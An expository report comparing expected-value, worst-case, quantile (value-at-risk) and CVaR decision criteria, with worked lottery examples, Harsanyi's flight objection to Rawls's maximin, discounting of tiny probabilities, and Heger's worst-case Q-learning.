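# Worst-case criteria, rare events, and quantile criteria that ignore low-probability outcomes

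## Expected, worst-case and quantile criteria

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among options whose results depend on chance. A decision criterion reduces each option's possible results to a single number, and the chooser takes the option with the best number. The most familiar criterion is expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their probabilities. In this average, a large enough possible gain can offset a small chance of disaster. Many decision-makers in medicine, engineering and finance want more protection against disaster than expected value provides.

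A worst-case criterion gives the most protection because it ranks every option by its worst possible result, however improbable. Rostek (2010) points out in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* that people who followed it literally would not invest or drive. A quantile criterion relaxes the rule. The chooser fixes a small probability α, say 1%, sets aside the worst results of each option up to that total probability, and judges the option by the worst result left. One very unlikely scenario can then no longer decide the choice, but it also no longer counts at all, however bad it is.

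### Policies and their returns

People often apply these criteria to sequences of decisions. A farmer fighting a pest may spray several times in a season, and each spraying changes what the next one can achieve. The usual model for such a sequence is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the system's possible states, the available actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action (the transition probabilities), and the rewards. The pest example comes from *Safe RL* (Petrik, 2023), a summer-school lecture on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns what to do from the rewards it receives. In this example, the state includes the pest population and the weather, an action is a choice of pesticide and amount, the transition probabilities describe how the population grows or shrinks, and the reward is the crop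 yield minus the cost of the pesticide.

A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each situation. Some policies look only at the current state, while others also use the history. Running a policy once produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and their total is the return of that run:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the return is the plain sum of the rewards.

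The weather differs from season to season, so the same policy yields different returns in different runs. The policy determines the probability of each return. Petrik plots the seasonal profit under three policies, each with an expected profit of $1,000, and the three distributions have quite different shapes. Ranked by expected value, the policies are tied. For ranking, a policy is a lottery over returns, and a few simple lotteries are enough to show how the criteria differ.

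### Three options under three criteria

Take these options:

- A pays 10 for certain.
- B pays 100 with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise.
- C pays 100 with probability 0.999 and loses 1,000,000 otherwise.

The expected-value criterion chooses the option whose return X has the largest expected value E(X), the sum of each outcome times its probability. E(X) is 10 for A, 0.999 × 100 = 99.9 for B, and 99.9 − 0.001 × 1,000,000 = −900.1 for C. The criterion therefore chooses B and ranks C last, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lowers C's expected return by 1,000, ten times its usual return of 100.

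The worst-case criterion selects the option with the largest min X, where the minimum is taken over all outcomes with probability above zero. It is called maximin for gains, because it maximises the minimum gain, and minimax for losses, because it minimises the maximum loss. The minima are 10, 0 and −1,000,000, so the criterion selects A.

The quantile criterion chooses the option with the largest

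Q_α(X) = inf{x : P(X ≤ x) ≥ α}.

Here P(X ≤ x) is the probability that the return is x or less, and "inf" means the smallest x that meets the condition. The quantile is the outcome at which the probabilities, added from the worst outcome to the best, first reach α. With α = 0.01, B's outcome of 0 contributes only 0.001, and the next outcome, 100, brings the sum to 1, so B's quantile is 100. C's is also 100, and A's is 10. The criterion therefore rejects A and ranks B and C equal.

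In reinforcement learning, Heger (1994) called this number the α-value. Banks call it value-at-risk (VaR) and usually state it as a loss. *Quantile Markov Decision Processes* (Li, Zhong and Brandeau, 2017) and *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) apply the formula above, with different letters, to the return of a policy.

The quantile also gives a guarantee, since the return is at least Q_α(X) with probability at least 1 − α. Li and colleagues give the example of a cloud-computing company that designs its service around the 0.01 quantile in order to satisfy 99% of its customers. A quantile is therefore closely related to a chance constraint, a requirement that must hold with at least a stated probability. Xia and Pan build their algorithms on the fact that the quantile exceeds a target λ exactly when the probability of a return at or below λ is less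 than α. With λ = 50 and α = 0.01, B and C both pass because each misses the target one time in a thousand, while A fails because it always misses.

The result depends heavily on α. If α is lowered to 0.0005, the quantile criterion no longer ignores the bad outcomes of B and C, which each have probability 0.001. The quantiles become 10, 0 and −1,000,000, the same as the worst cases, so A ranks first.

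When the number of outcomes is finite, the quantile and worst-case criteria always agree for small enough α. Let m be an option's worst outcome and p its probability. If 0 < α ≤ p, then Q_α(X) = m, because P(X ≤ m) = p ≥ α and P(X ≤ x) = 0 for every x below m. So if α is no larger than the smallest such p among the options, each option gets the same score under both criteria. Rostek accordingly treats maximin as the member of the quantile family with α = 0.

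With infinitely many outcomes, the quantile can fail to match the minimum at every positive α. A return equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 has a quantile of α, which approaches the minimum of 0 as α shrinks but never reaches it. A return that follows a bell curve has no minimum, and its quantile falls without limit as α shrinks.

### What each criterion disregards

The worst-case criterion depends only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. It still ranks A above B if B's chance of paying nothing falls from one in a thousand to one in a billion. As Rostek grants, this suits a chooser who has no information about probabilities, but such information is often available for at least some of the outcomes. A quantile criterion can use partial information. For example, knowing that B's chance of paying nothing is under 1% is enough to establish that its quantile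 at α = 0.01 is 100.

The quantile ignores severity. B and C tie at α = 0.01 because only the probability of the discarded outcomes matters, so a loss of a million counts the same as a payment of zero. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, regard this as good or bad depending on the purpose. It helps when estimates of extreme losses are poor, because a bad guess about a loss that nobody has observed cannot distort the choice. It does harm when a decision-maker can take on such losses. Their example is the "naked" option, which a trader sells without holding anything to cover it. The chance of an extremely high loss is very small, and value-at-risk may not reflect it. Whether the tie between B and C is a defect therefore depends on how far the chooser trusts the figures 0.001 and 1,000,000, and if both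 are reliable, ranking B and C equal is a mistake.

The criterion also ignores gains above the quantile. If A instead pays 10 with probability 0.02 and a million with probability 0.98, its quantile at α = 0.01 is still 10, so it ranks below an option that pays 11 for certain. In Rostek's analysis, the chooser focuses on one typical outcome and needs to know only whether the others are better or worse than it. This is an advantage when outcomes have an order but no scale, as with school grades or careers, because averaging them would require made-up numbers. Money does have a scale, and ignoring it is harder to defend. Rostek advises against the criterion wherever the spread of outcomes is itself a concern.

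### Conditional value-at-risk

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) puts the severity of bad outcomes back. It is the average outcome within the worst α of cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, gave it that name, and a common alternative is expected shortfall. Acerbi and Tasche (2002), in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*, show that it equals the average of all the quantiles from 0 up to α. For gains,

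CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q_u(X) du.

For B at α = 0.01, the worst 1% of cases consists of the 0.1% in which B pays nothing and another 0.9% in which it pays 100. The average is (0.001 × 0 + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = 90. For C it is (0.001 × (−1,000,000) + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = −99,910. A still scores 10, so B ranks first and C last.

| | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 10 | 99.9 | −900.1 | B |
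| Worst case | 10 | 0 | −1,000,000 | A |
| Quantile, α = 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 100 | B or C |
| CVaR, α = 0.01 | 10 | 90 | −99,910 | B |
| Quantile, α = 0.0005 | 10 | 0 | −1,000,000 | A |

The 0.9% in the calculation is easy to get wrong because only part of the probability of the outcome 100 belongs to the worst 1%. Sarykalin and colleagues warn against the popular belief that CVaR is the average of all outcomes beyond the quantile. For C, averaging only the outcomes strictly below the quantile, 100, gives −1,000,000. Including 100 in the average is also wrong, because it covers all of C's outcomes and gives the expected value, −900.1.

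CVaR is also continuous in α, as Acerbi and Tasche prove, whereas a quantile can jump. As α rises past 0.001, C's quantile jumps from −1,000,000 to 100, while its CVaR rises gradually. The quantile can jump just as far when α is fixed and the probabilities change. At α = 0.01, C's quantile would be 100 if the chance of its loss were 0.009, and −1,000,000 if the chance were 0.011. Distinguishing those two probabilities takes roughly ten thousand observations.

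Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and Khodadadian (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Quantile Objectives*, say that this sensitivity makes quantiles hard to optimise reliably when a program has to learn the transition probabilities from data. To address this, they average the quantiles over a short interval just below α. Extending that interval down to 0 would turn the average into CVaR.

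The drawback of this smoothness is that CVaR is only as reliable as the estimates of the extreme losses. In option C, every 100,000 added to the loss lowers the CVaR at α = 0.01 by 10,000, whether the addition is based on evidence or a guess. Sarykalin and colleagues caution that CVaR can perform worse than value-at-risk on new data when the model of the extremes is wrong.

### Chance in the process and ignorance about it

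So far every probability has been known, and only the outcome has been uncertain. This is outcome uncertainty, also called inherent or aleatoric uncertainty. Model uncertainty, also called parameter or epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance of the probabilities themselves. *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a coin. More flips narrow down the coin's bias, but each flip stays as random as before. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes a similar point with an arcade game. Someone designing a player without knowing which game it will face has model uncertainty. Even once the game is known to be Tetris, the shape of the next piece is still random.

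In Petrik's pest problem, the weather is a source of outcome uncertainty and the pest's response to the pesticide is a source of model uncertainty. Petrik adds that an unknown model stays the same from run to run. Weather varies between seasons, so bad luck tends to average out over time, but a farmer who has misjudged the pest repeats the same error every season.

"Worst case" means something different in each setting, and García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give it two definitions. Under outcome uncertainty the minimum runs over the possible courses of events, as it did for A, B and C above. Under model uncertainty it runs over a set of candidate models, and the score of a policy is its expected return under the least favourable of them:

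max over policies π of min over models p in P of E(R | π, p).

P is the uncertainty set, which *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes as a set of plausible scenarios. This criterion takes the worst case over the models in P, but it still uses expected value within each model, so good and bad luck average out there.

The worst-case criteria over models and over outcomes can choose different options. Suppose the chance of the bad outcome in B and C is unknown but lies between 0.0005 and 0.002. Under the least favourable model, the chance is 0.002, and the expected return is 99.8 for B and −1,900.2 for C, compared with 10 for A. The criterion over models therefore chooses B, although the criterion over outcomes chooses A. A wider set of models can make the criterion over models more cautious. If the unknown probability may be anything from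 0 to 1, B always returns nothing under the least favourable model, so the criterion over models also chooses A.

A quantile criterion can also be applied to models. The decision-maker ignores the least favourable models, up to a total probability of α, and uses the worst expected return among the rest. This requires a probability for each model, and Petrik notes that this distribution is often unknown.

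### Letters and signs

Papers on these criteria use conflicting notation, and a reader who moves between them can easily take a cautious setting for a reckless one. The setting written here as α = 0.01 appears in the following forms:

- Li and colleagues, Rostek and Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues write τ = 0.01 and count outcomes as gains.
- Xia and Pan and Petrik write α = 0.01, also for gains.
- Acerbi and Tasche write α = 0.01 for gains but put a minus sign in front of VaR and expected shortfall, so that a loss comes out positive.
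- Sarykalin and colleagues write α = 0.99 and count outcomes as losses.
- Rockafellar and Uryasev write β = 0.99 for losses, and use α for the loss threshold itself.

The CVaR of option C is therefore −99,910 in some of these papers and 99,910 in others, where smaller is better. Definitions also differ when the probabilities of the worst outcomes add up to exactly α. At α = 0.001, the formula above gives C a quantile of −1,000,000, while Acerbi and Tasche's upper quantile, which Petrik also uses for value-at-risk, gives 100.

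García and Fernández define "return" as an expected total, whereas in this report it means the total of a single run, which varies by chance. They also use "minimax" for a rule that maximises the smallest gain. A "99% value-at-risk" in finance and a 0.01 quantile in reinforcement learning correspond to the same point of a distribution, with the sign reversed.

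## A job offer that requires a flight: Harsanyi's argument against maximin

A well-known argument against the worst-case criterion comes from the economist John Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975). Harsanyi imagines someone in New York who is offered two jobs at the same time. One is a tedious, badly paid job in the city. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so they would have to fly there, and the plane might crash.

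The worst outcome of choosing Chicago is death in a plane crash, which is worse than a poor job, the worst outcome of staying in New York. Maximin therefore requires the New York job, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job is. Harsanyi adds that anyone who took the rule seriously could never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married. His alternative is expected utility, which is expected value with each outcome measured by how much it matters to the chooser instead of in money.

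### The steps of the argument

The argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A rational chooser ranks options by their worst possible outcome, and every outcome with a probability above zero counts as possible.
2. The worst possible outcome of the New York job is a poor job.
3. The plane has some chance of crashing, so the worst possible outcome of the Chicago job is death.
4. Death is worse than a poor job.
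5. It follows that a rational chooser takes the New York job, whatever the chance of a crash and however good the Chicago job.
6. But if a crash is unlikely enough and the Chicago job attractive enough, a rational chooser takes the Chicago job.

Steps 5 and 6 contradict each other. Harsanyi keeps step 6 and gives up step 1.

In step 2, Harsanyi makes the simplifying assumption that the chance of dying soon from any cause other than a plane crash is zero. Without this assumption, death is the worst outcome of both jobs, so maximin ranks them equally. This hardly helps maximin, because although it no longer rules out the flight, it can't be used to choose between the jobs, and the same would happen in most everyday choices.

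Step 6 assumes that a chooser can weigh a small risk of death against a better job. The payoffs of options A and C from the previous section can serve as utilities: 10 for the New York job, 100 for the Chicago job and −1,000,000 for death. If the chance of a crash is p, the Chicago job has an expected utility of 100(1 − p) − 1,000,000p. This is more than 10 as long as p is below 90/1,000,100, or about 1 in 11,000. A chooser who gives death a larger negative utility will accept only a smaller risk, but will still accept some risk as long as that utility is finite. Only someone who regards death as infinitely bad can reject step 6, and that person would also have to refuse other small risks of death, such as crossing a street.

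A quantile criterion drops the second half of step 1. It still judges each option by a single bad outcome, but it ignores outcomes in the worst fraction α of cases. With α = 0.01 and a crash risk of one in a million, the Chicago job scores 100 and the chooser takes it.

Maximising the quantile also leads to taking the Chicago job, but not for Harsanyi's reason. Harsanyi thinks the choice should depend on both the chance of a crash and the strength of the preference for Chicago. At α = 0.01, a quantile maximiser would board a plane with a 1-in-200 chance of crashing, even for a job only slightly better than the one in New York. With the figures above, that flight has an expected utility of about −4,900.

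Harsanyi argues that maximin violates continuity, because behaviour should not depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune however small its probability becomes. The quantile criterion meets this requirement in the job example, since the crash no longer affects the choice once its probability falls below α. But the crash's effect disappears abruptly at that threshold, whereas expected utility would reduce its weight gradually.

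### Rawls's reply

Harsanyi was criticizing *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls asks which principles people would choose for their society in an "original position", behind a veil of ignorance that hides their talents and social position. His answer includes the difference principle, which permits inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. Rawls compares their reasoning to maximin, since each person has to consider ending up among the worst-off.

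The book does not recommend maximin for choices in general, and says so. Section 26 lists three features of a situation that make the rule plausible:

- The chooser has good reason to distrust any estimate of the probabilities.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Rawls illustrates the rule with three decisions, whose results depend on unknown circumstances. The figures are gains and losses in hundreds of dollars.

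| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects decision 3, which gains at least $500. If the three circumstances are equally likely, decision 3 also has the highest expected gain, about $633 against $433 for each of the others. This fits Harsanyi's claim that maximin gives sensible advice only when expected utility gives much the same advice. If the probability of circumstance 1 falls below about 21%, with the rest split equally between the other two, maximin still selects decision 3, but decision 2 has a higher expected gain. A chooser who cares little about money beyond the first $500 could still defend decision 3, but its expected utility would then be high too.

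The flight has only one of Rawls's three features, an outcome that the chooser could hardly accept. Crash rates are well documented, and the chooser cares a great deal about getting a better job than the one in New York. The example is therefore no objection to Rawls's limited use of maximin. It is still a good objection to maximin as a general criterion, which Rawls and Harsanyi both reject. Gustafsson (2018) points out in *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* that Rawls rejected maximin both for choices with known probabilities and as a general rule for choices without them.

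Rawls himself had raised a similar difficulty in section 26. Suppose one option pays either 0 or n, and another pays either 1/n or 1. Maximin selects the second, because 1/n is more than 0. When n is 1,000, the chooser gives up a possible 1,000 to guarantee at least a thousandth. Rawls concedes that this becomes irrational for large n, but replies that a just society would not face such choices, because raising the prospects of the better-off there tends to raise those of the worst-off. His reply therefore depends on evidence about how economies work.

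In 1974 Rawls further separated the difference principle from the decision rule. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, calls the maximin criterion of fairness and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things" and sets out to defend the first without the second. The abstract of his other 1974 reply to critics describes risk aversion "as a consequence, not as an assumption" of the argument. Mandle (2015), in *Maximin rule of choice*, also quotes Rawls as saying that merely stipulating maximin reasoning "would indeed have been no argument at all".

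In his postscript, Harsanyi responds to a different part of the 1974 defence, Rawls's statement that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". Rawls was answering examples such as a doctor who has enough antibiotic for only one of two pneumonia patients. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. The difference principle favours the cancer patient because that patient is worse off. Rawls replied that the principle does not apply on this scale, so Harsanyi enlarged the example to a country that must divide its medical staff among several hundred thousand patients. The larger example answers Rawls's point about scale, but it is about fairness between people, while the flight example is about one person's risk.

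A worst-case principle of fairness can still have odd implications for risk. In Gustafsson's example, Alice and Bob can each have a well-being of 2 for certain, or a fair coin can decide which of them gets 5 and which gets 1. The coin toss gives each of them an expected well-being of 3, but it always leaves one of them with 1. The difference principle, if applied to final outcomes, therefore forbids the toss, even though both people expect to do better with it. Rawls favoured applying the principle to people's expectations beforehand, which avoids this particular result.

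The remaining disagreement is over Harsanyi's claim that nobody can really choose without probabilities. Suppose someone is offered, for free, a choice between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. If they pick the first, they are treating a win as at least as likely as a loss. By the same reasoning, Harsanyi says, a maximin chooser acts as if the worst outcome were certain or nearly so. This fairly describes someone who would refuse the Chicago job at any salary. A single refusal is much weaker evidence of such a belief, since with the utilities above, a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 would justify it.

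In *Minimizing Maximin*, Hubin raises a different objection to Rawls, that a lack of probabilities is a reason against using expected utility but not by itself a reason for using maximin. It is not a reason for using a quantile either, because a quantile needs at least a bound on the probability of the bad outcomes.

Mongin and Pivato (2021), in *Rawls's difference principle and maximin rule of allocation*, use a more general formula called min-of-means. It calculates an option's average utility under each of several possible weightings and scores the option by the lowest average. Allowing every weighting gives maximin, while allowing only the equal weighting gives the average that Harsanyi favours. In the flight example, the weightings are possible crash probabilities. If someone knows only that the risk is at most 1 in 100,000, the lowest expected utility for Chicago is about 90, so they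 would accept the job. Min-of-means is the worst-case criterion over models from the previous section, and unlike a quantile, it takes into account how bad death is.

### Treating small probabilities as zero

The idea of ignoring very unlikely outcomes is much older than quantile maximisation, and it began with a puzzle about gains, the St. Petersburg game. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 2 for heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third and so on. The nth toss contributes (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1 to the expected value. Because the number of possible tosses is unlimited, the expected value is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play.

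Nicolaus Bernoulli, the mathematician who devised the puzzle, suggested a solution in 1714. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and assumed to be zero" (translation quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*).

The French naturalist Buffon argued in a 1777 essay on "moral arithmetic" that people may treat any probability below 1 in 10,000 as zero. He chose that threshold because, by his mortality tables, a man of 56 had about a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying within a day, and such men did not worry about it. In the St. Petersburg game, this rule removes every result from the fourteenth toss on, because 1/2¹⁴ is 1 in 16,384. The thirteen remaining results each contribute 1 to the expected value, so the game is worth 13.

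Modern defenders have revived the idea for other games that expected utility handles badly. One is the Pasadena game, in which the coin's results alternate between larger and larger gains and losses. Its expected value depends on the order in which the terms are added, so it has no definite value. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality*, solves this by holding that for every lottery there is some probability so small that a rational chooser need not consider outcomes less likely than that. The argument is that a decision, like a machined part, only has to be right within some tolerance. Dropping the remote outcomes leaves a finite sum, which is the same in any order.

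Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that people who maximise expected utility in games like St. Petersburg would, with high probability, end up needlessly poor. Monton therefore treats very small probabilities as zero whatever is at stake, and calls this Nicolausian discounting. The aim is to avoid fanaticism, which *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, defines as the view that any chance of a prize, however small, is better than any sure benefit if the prize is large enough. In charity research, Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* discusses the practice as one of the decision theories in a tool that helps donors divide their giving.

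Nicolausian discounting and quantile maximisation both ignore rare events, but they evaluate the remaining outcomes differently. A discounter deletes each outcome whose probability is below the threshold and takes the expected utility of the rest. A quantile maximiser applies α to the total probability of the worst outcomes, not to each outcome separately. In the St. Petersburg game, half the probability is on the lowest prize, so the quantile is 2 for every α up to 0.5, while a discounter using Buffon's threshold values the game at 13. The discounter's value is higher because it includes the larger prizes whose probabilities meet the threshold, none of which affect a low quantile.

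### Objections to ignoring small probabilities

Whether a rule ignores outcomes one by one or by their total probability matters most when someone describes the outcomes in more detail. Suppose the crash risk is 1 in 5,000, which is above Buffon's threshold, so the discounter counts it and stays in New York. If the same risk is divided into four equally likely kinds of crash, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000. All four are below the threshold, so the discounter ignores them and flies. A quantile maximiser with α = 0.0001 adds the four probabilities and stays in New York under both descriptions.

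| Risk of a crash | Expected utility | Worst case | Discounting below 1 in 10,000 | Quantile, α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Chicago | New York | Chicago | Chicago |
| 1 in 5,000, one outcome | New York | New York | New York | New York |
| 1 in 5,000, four outcomes | New York | New York | Chicago | New York |

A discounter could reply that we should merge outcomes of equal value before deleting any. That works only if all four crashes are exactly equally bad, which they would not be if, for instance, the victim's family received a few dollars more after one kind of crash than after another.

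Deleting low-probability outcomes can also make a chooser prefer an option that is worse in every case, which violates dominance, one of the least disputed principles of rational choice. For example, a ticket might be drawn at random from 100,000 numbered tickets and pay $100 plus its number in cents. Each payment has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so a chooser who applies Buffon's threshold deletes them all and values the draw at nothing. That chooser would therefore prefer a flat $100, even though every ticket pays more.

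Quantile maximisation avoids this error. If X pays at least as much as Y in every case, P(X ≤ x) is never larger than P(Y ≤ x), so X's quantile is at least as high as Y's. In the ticket example with α = 0.0001, the draw scores $100.10 and beats the flat payment. Two options can still tie when one is clearly better, as options B and C did in the previous section.

Isaacs (2016), in *Probabilities Cannot Be Rationally Neglected*, argues that Smith's proposal must either violate dominance or allow arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards. The tickets also illustrate the second problem. Suppose one bet pays one cent but kills the player if ticket 1 comes up, another does the same for ticket 2, and so on through all 100,000. A discounter who ignores each risk can accept every bet, and so accept certain death for $1,000. A quantile maximiser who is offered all the bets as a package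 adds up the risks and refuses, but accepts the same bets if they are offered separately, because each risk is below α. Preventing a build-up of small risks therefore requires evaluating the decisions together.

Smith's principle allows the threshold to vary from lottery to lottery, so someone facing 100,000 tickets could choose a lower threshold. Another repair, Tail Discounting, orders the outcomes, ignores a small total probability at the extremes and takes the expected utility of the middle. Cibinel (2023) argues that such repairs fail because any precise procedure, including Tail Discounting, leads either to verdicts as fanatical as those the theory was meant to avoid or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies. A quantile criterion with a fixed α cannot produce circular preferences, because it gives each option a single number that does not depend on the alternatives. A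 low quantile also avoids fanaticism, because a tiny chance of a prize does not change it.

Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* shows that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory ranks any sure benefit below a tiny chance of a large enough one. A timid theory permits refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C.

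A series of tickets shows that the quantile criterion is timid. The first ticket pays 10 with probability 0.999 and otherwise nothing. Each later ticket multiplies the prize by ten and the probability of winning by 0.999. At α = 0.01, the score rises tenfold with each ticket up to the tenth, which wins with probability 0.99004. The eleventh wins with probability 0.98905, so its chance of paying nothing exceeds 1% and its score is zero. A quantile maximiser would choose the tenth ticket over the eleventh even if the eleventh's prize were a billion times larger, to avoid an extra 0.1% chance of getting nothing.

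The choice of threshold is a problem for both rules. Buffon consulted the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, Nicolaus's cousin, who liked the principle but thought the threshold should be ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000, because the mortality tables included people who were already ill and a healthy man's chance of dying within a day was lower. A quantile maximiser would take a flight with a crash risk of 1 in 50,000 at α = 0.0001 but not at α = 0.00001. With the utilities above, a discounter would fly under either threshold, because counting the risk only lowers the expected utility of the Chicago job to about 80. If death were ten times worse, at −10,000,000, the discounter's decision would depend on the threshold too. In some uses of a quantile, the context determines α, such as when a company has promised to serve 99% of customers, but a person deciding whether to fly has to choose α without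 such a promise.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, further objects that people who exclude improbable states will refuse any bet on them. Insurance is such a bet, and a quantile maximiser can refuse it too. Suppose someone holding option C, with its one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million, could insure fully against the loss for 1 unit. The policy would raise the expected return from −900.1 to about 99, but at α = 0.01 it would lower the quantile from 100 to 99, so a quantile maximiser would decline it.

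### The axioms behind quantile maximisation

Harsanyi also makes a more general argument than the flight example. He says that anyone whose choices satisfy a few compelling postulates must act as if maximising expected utility with some set of subjective probabilities. The two postulates he quotes are that preferences must be transitive and that a more valuable prize must be better than a less valuable one when the probability is the same.

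A quantile maximiser satisfies transitivity but not Harsanyi's postulate about prizes. For example, if two tickets each win with probability 0.5, one paying 100 and the other 1,000, and both pay nothing on a loss, then both score zero at α = 0.01 and the chooser is indifferent. This gives anyone who finds the postulate as compelling as Harsanyi does a reason, unrelated to rare events, to reject quantile maximisation.

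The economist Charles Manski gave quantile maximisation an early formal treatment in *Ordinal utility models of decision making under uncertainty* (1988). Manski studied rules that use only the order of the outcomes. One maximises a quantile, and another maximises the probability of doing better than a fixed target. For a quantile the key fact is that

Q_α(u(X)) = u(Q_α(X))

for any continuous, increasing scale of value u. Changing the scale changes the scores but never the ranking. The person with two job offers would only have to say that death is worse than the New York job and that the New York job is worse than the Chicago one. Expected utility needs a number for death, and the earlier result of 1 in 11,000 came entirely from setting that number at −1,000,000. The quantile avoids that guess, but for the same reason it cannot register how much the chooser wants the Chicago job.

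In 2010, Rostek went further by asking which patterns of choice would reveal that someone is maximising a quantile. Rostek started from the framework of the statistician Leonard Savage, who had derived both probabilities and expected utility from axioms about preferences, and weakened his monotonicity condition. Under that condition, a better result in any event that matters must make an option better. A quantile maximiser instead judges each option by a pivotal outcome, and changing another result affects the ranking only if it moves that result across the pivotal outcome. The weaker condition and the other axioms are enough to derive subjective probabilities and a fixed quantile from the person's choices. Someone can therefore have definite beliefs about probabilities without being committed to expected utility, contrary to what Harsanyi's argument suggests.

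Quantile maximisation violates Savage's sure-thing principle, which says that a part of the situation that is identical under both options should not affect the choice between them. Suppose that in the job example α is 0.01 and the risk of a crash is 0.5%. The quantile maximiser takes the Chicago job. Now add a 0.6% chance of dying before either job begins, which is the same whichever offer the person accepts. The total chance of death is 0.6% with the New York job, still below α, but about 1.1% with the Chicago job. The quantile of the Chicago option falls from an excellent job to death, so the added risk makes the person stay in New York, even though staying does nothing to reduce it.

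## Heger's three-state problem and the cliff world: worst-case reinforcement learning

Harsanyi's argument concerns a single choice by someone who already knows what each option can lead to, whereas a reinforcement learning agent makes many choices and has to find out by trial what can go wrong. In the early 1990s, most researchers in the field judged a policy by its expected return. Heger (1994), in *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning*, warned that this criterion can be "treacherous" and offered an algorithm for learning the policy with the best worst case. Other researchers then found that a learner that considers only the worst case can behave absurdly, which is a new form of Harsanyi's objection to maximin. Heger's α-value, which ignores sufficiently rare outcomes, is one response.

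### One unit of expected return against 266 in the worst case

Heger illustrated the expected-value and worst-case criteria with a three-state process, which García and Fernández reproduce in their survey. Policy π has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but a worst-case return of only 44 + 2γ, while policy μ always returns 310 + 2γ. The 2γ is a reward of 2 on the second step, so the policies differ only in what they earn on the first. Policy π is better under the expected-value criterion, and μ is better under the worst-case criterion.

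Choosing μ over π lowers the expected return by 1 and raises the worst return by 266. Many people would accept that trade. But the worst-case criterion ignores expected return, so it would still favor μ if π had an expected return of a million.

The quantile criterion's choice depends on p, the probability of π's poor return. Suppose that π has only one other possible return, G + 2γ. The average has to come to 311 + 2γ, so

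G = (311 − 44p) / (1 − p),

which is more than 311 for every p above zero. If α is no larger than p, the quantile of π is 44 + 2γ and the criterion picks μ. If α is larger than p, the quantile is G + 2γ and the criterion picks π. The choice switches exactly at α = p.

With p at 1 in 90, for example, G is 314. Leaving out the 2γ that both policies share, the scores are:

| | π | μ | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
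| Expected value | 311 | 310 | π |
| Worst case | 44 | 310 | μ |
| Quantile, α = 0.01 | 44 | 310 | μ |
| Quantile, α = 0.05 | 314 | 310 | π |
| CVaR, α = 0.05 | 254 | 310 | μ |

At α = 0.05, a quantile maximiser accepts a 1-in-90 chance of falling 266 units short to gain 4 extra units otherwise. CVaR, which takes the size of the shortfall into account, favours μ until α passes 0.75.

### Learning the worst case from experience

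Heger's algorithm, Q̂-learning, is a variant of Q-learning, a standard method that needs no advance knowledge of the transition probabilities. For each state s and action a, Q-learning stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and acting as well as possible afterwards. When the agent takes a, receives the reward r and arrives in state s′, Q-learning computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), with the maximum taken over the actions a′ available in s′. It then moves Q(s, a) a fraction η of the way towards the target, so that good and bad luck average out over many visits.

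Q̂-learning replaces the averaging with a minimum:

Q̂(s, a) ← min( Q̂(s, a), r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ).

One update has four steps:

1. The agent takes action a in state s and observes the reward r and the next state s′.
2. It looks up the highest Q̂ value among the actions available in s′.
3. It multiplies that value by γ and adds r, which gives the target.
4. If the target is lower than the stored Q̂(s, a), the target replaces it. Otherwise nothing changes.

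Step 2 takes a maximum because the agent will choose its own next action. The minimum in step 4 handles chance, which the agent does not control. Heger stated the problem as minimizing costs, and this is the equivalent version for rewards.

The new value is the smaller of the old value and another number, so a Q̂ value can fall but never rise. The starting values therefore have to be high. An agent that started every value at 0 in a problem with only positive rewards would learn nothing.

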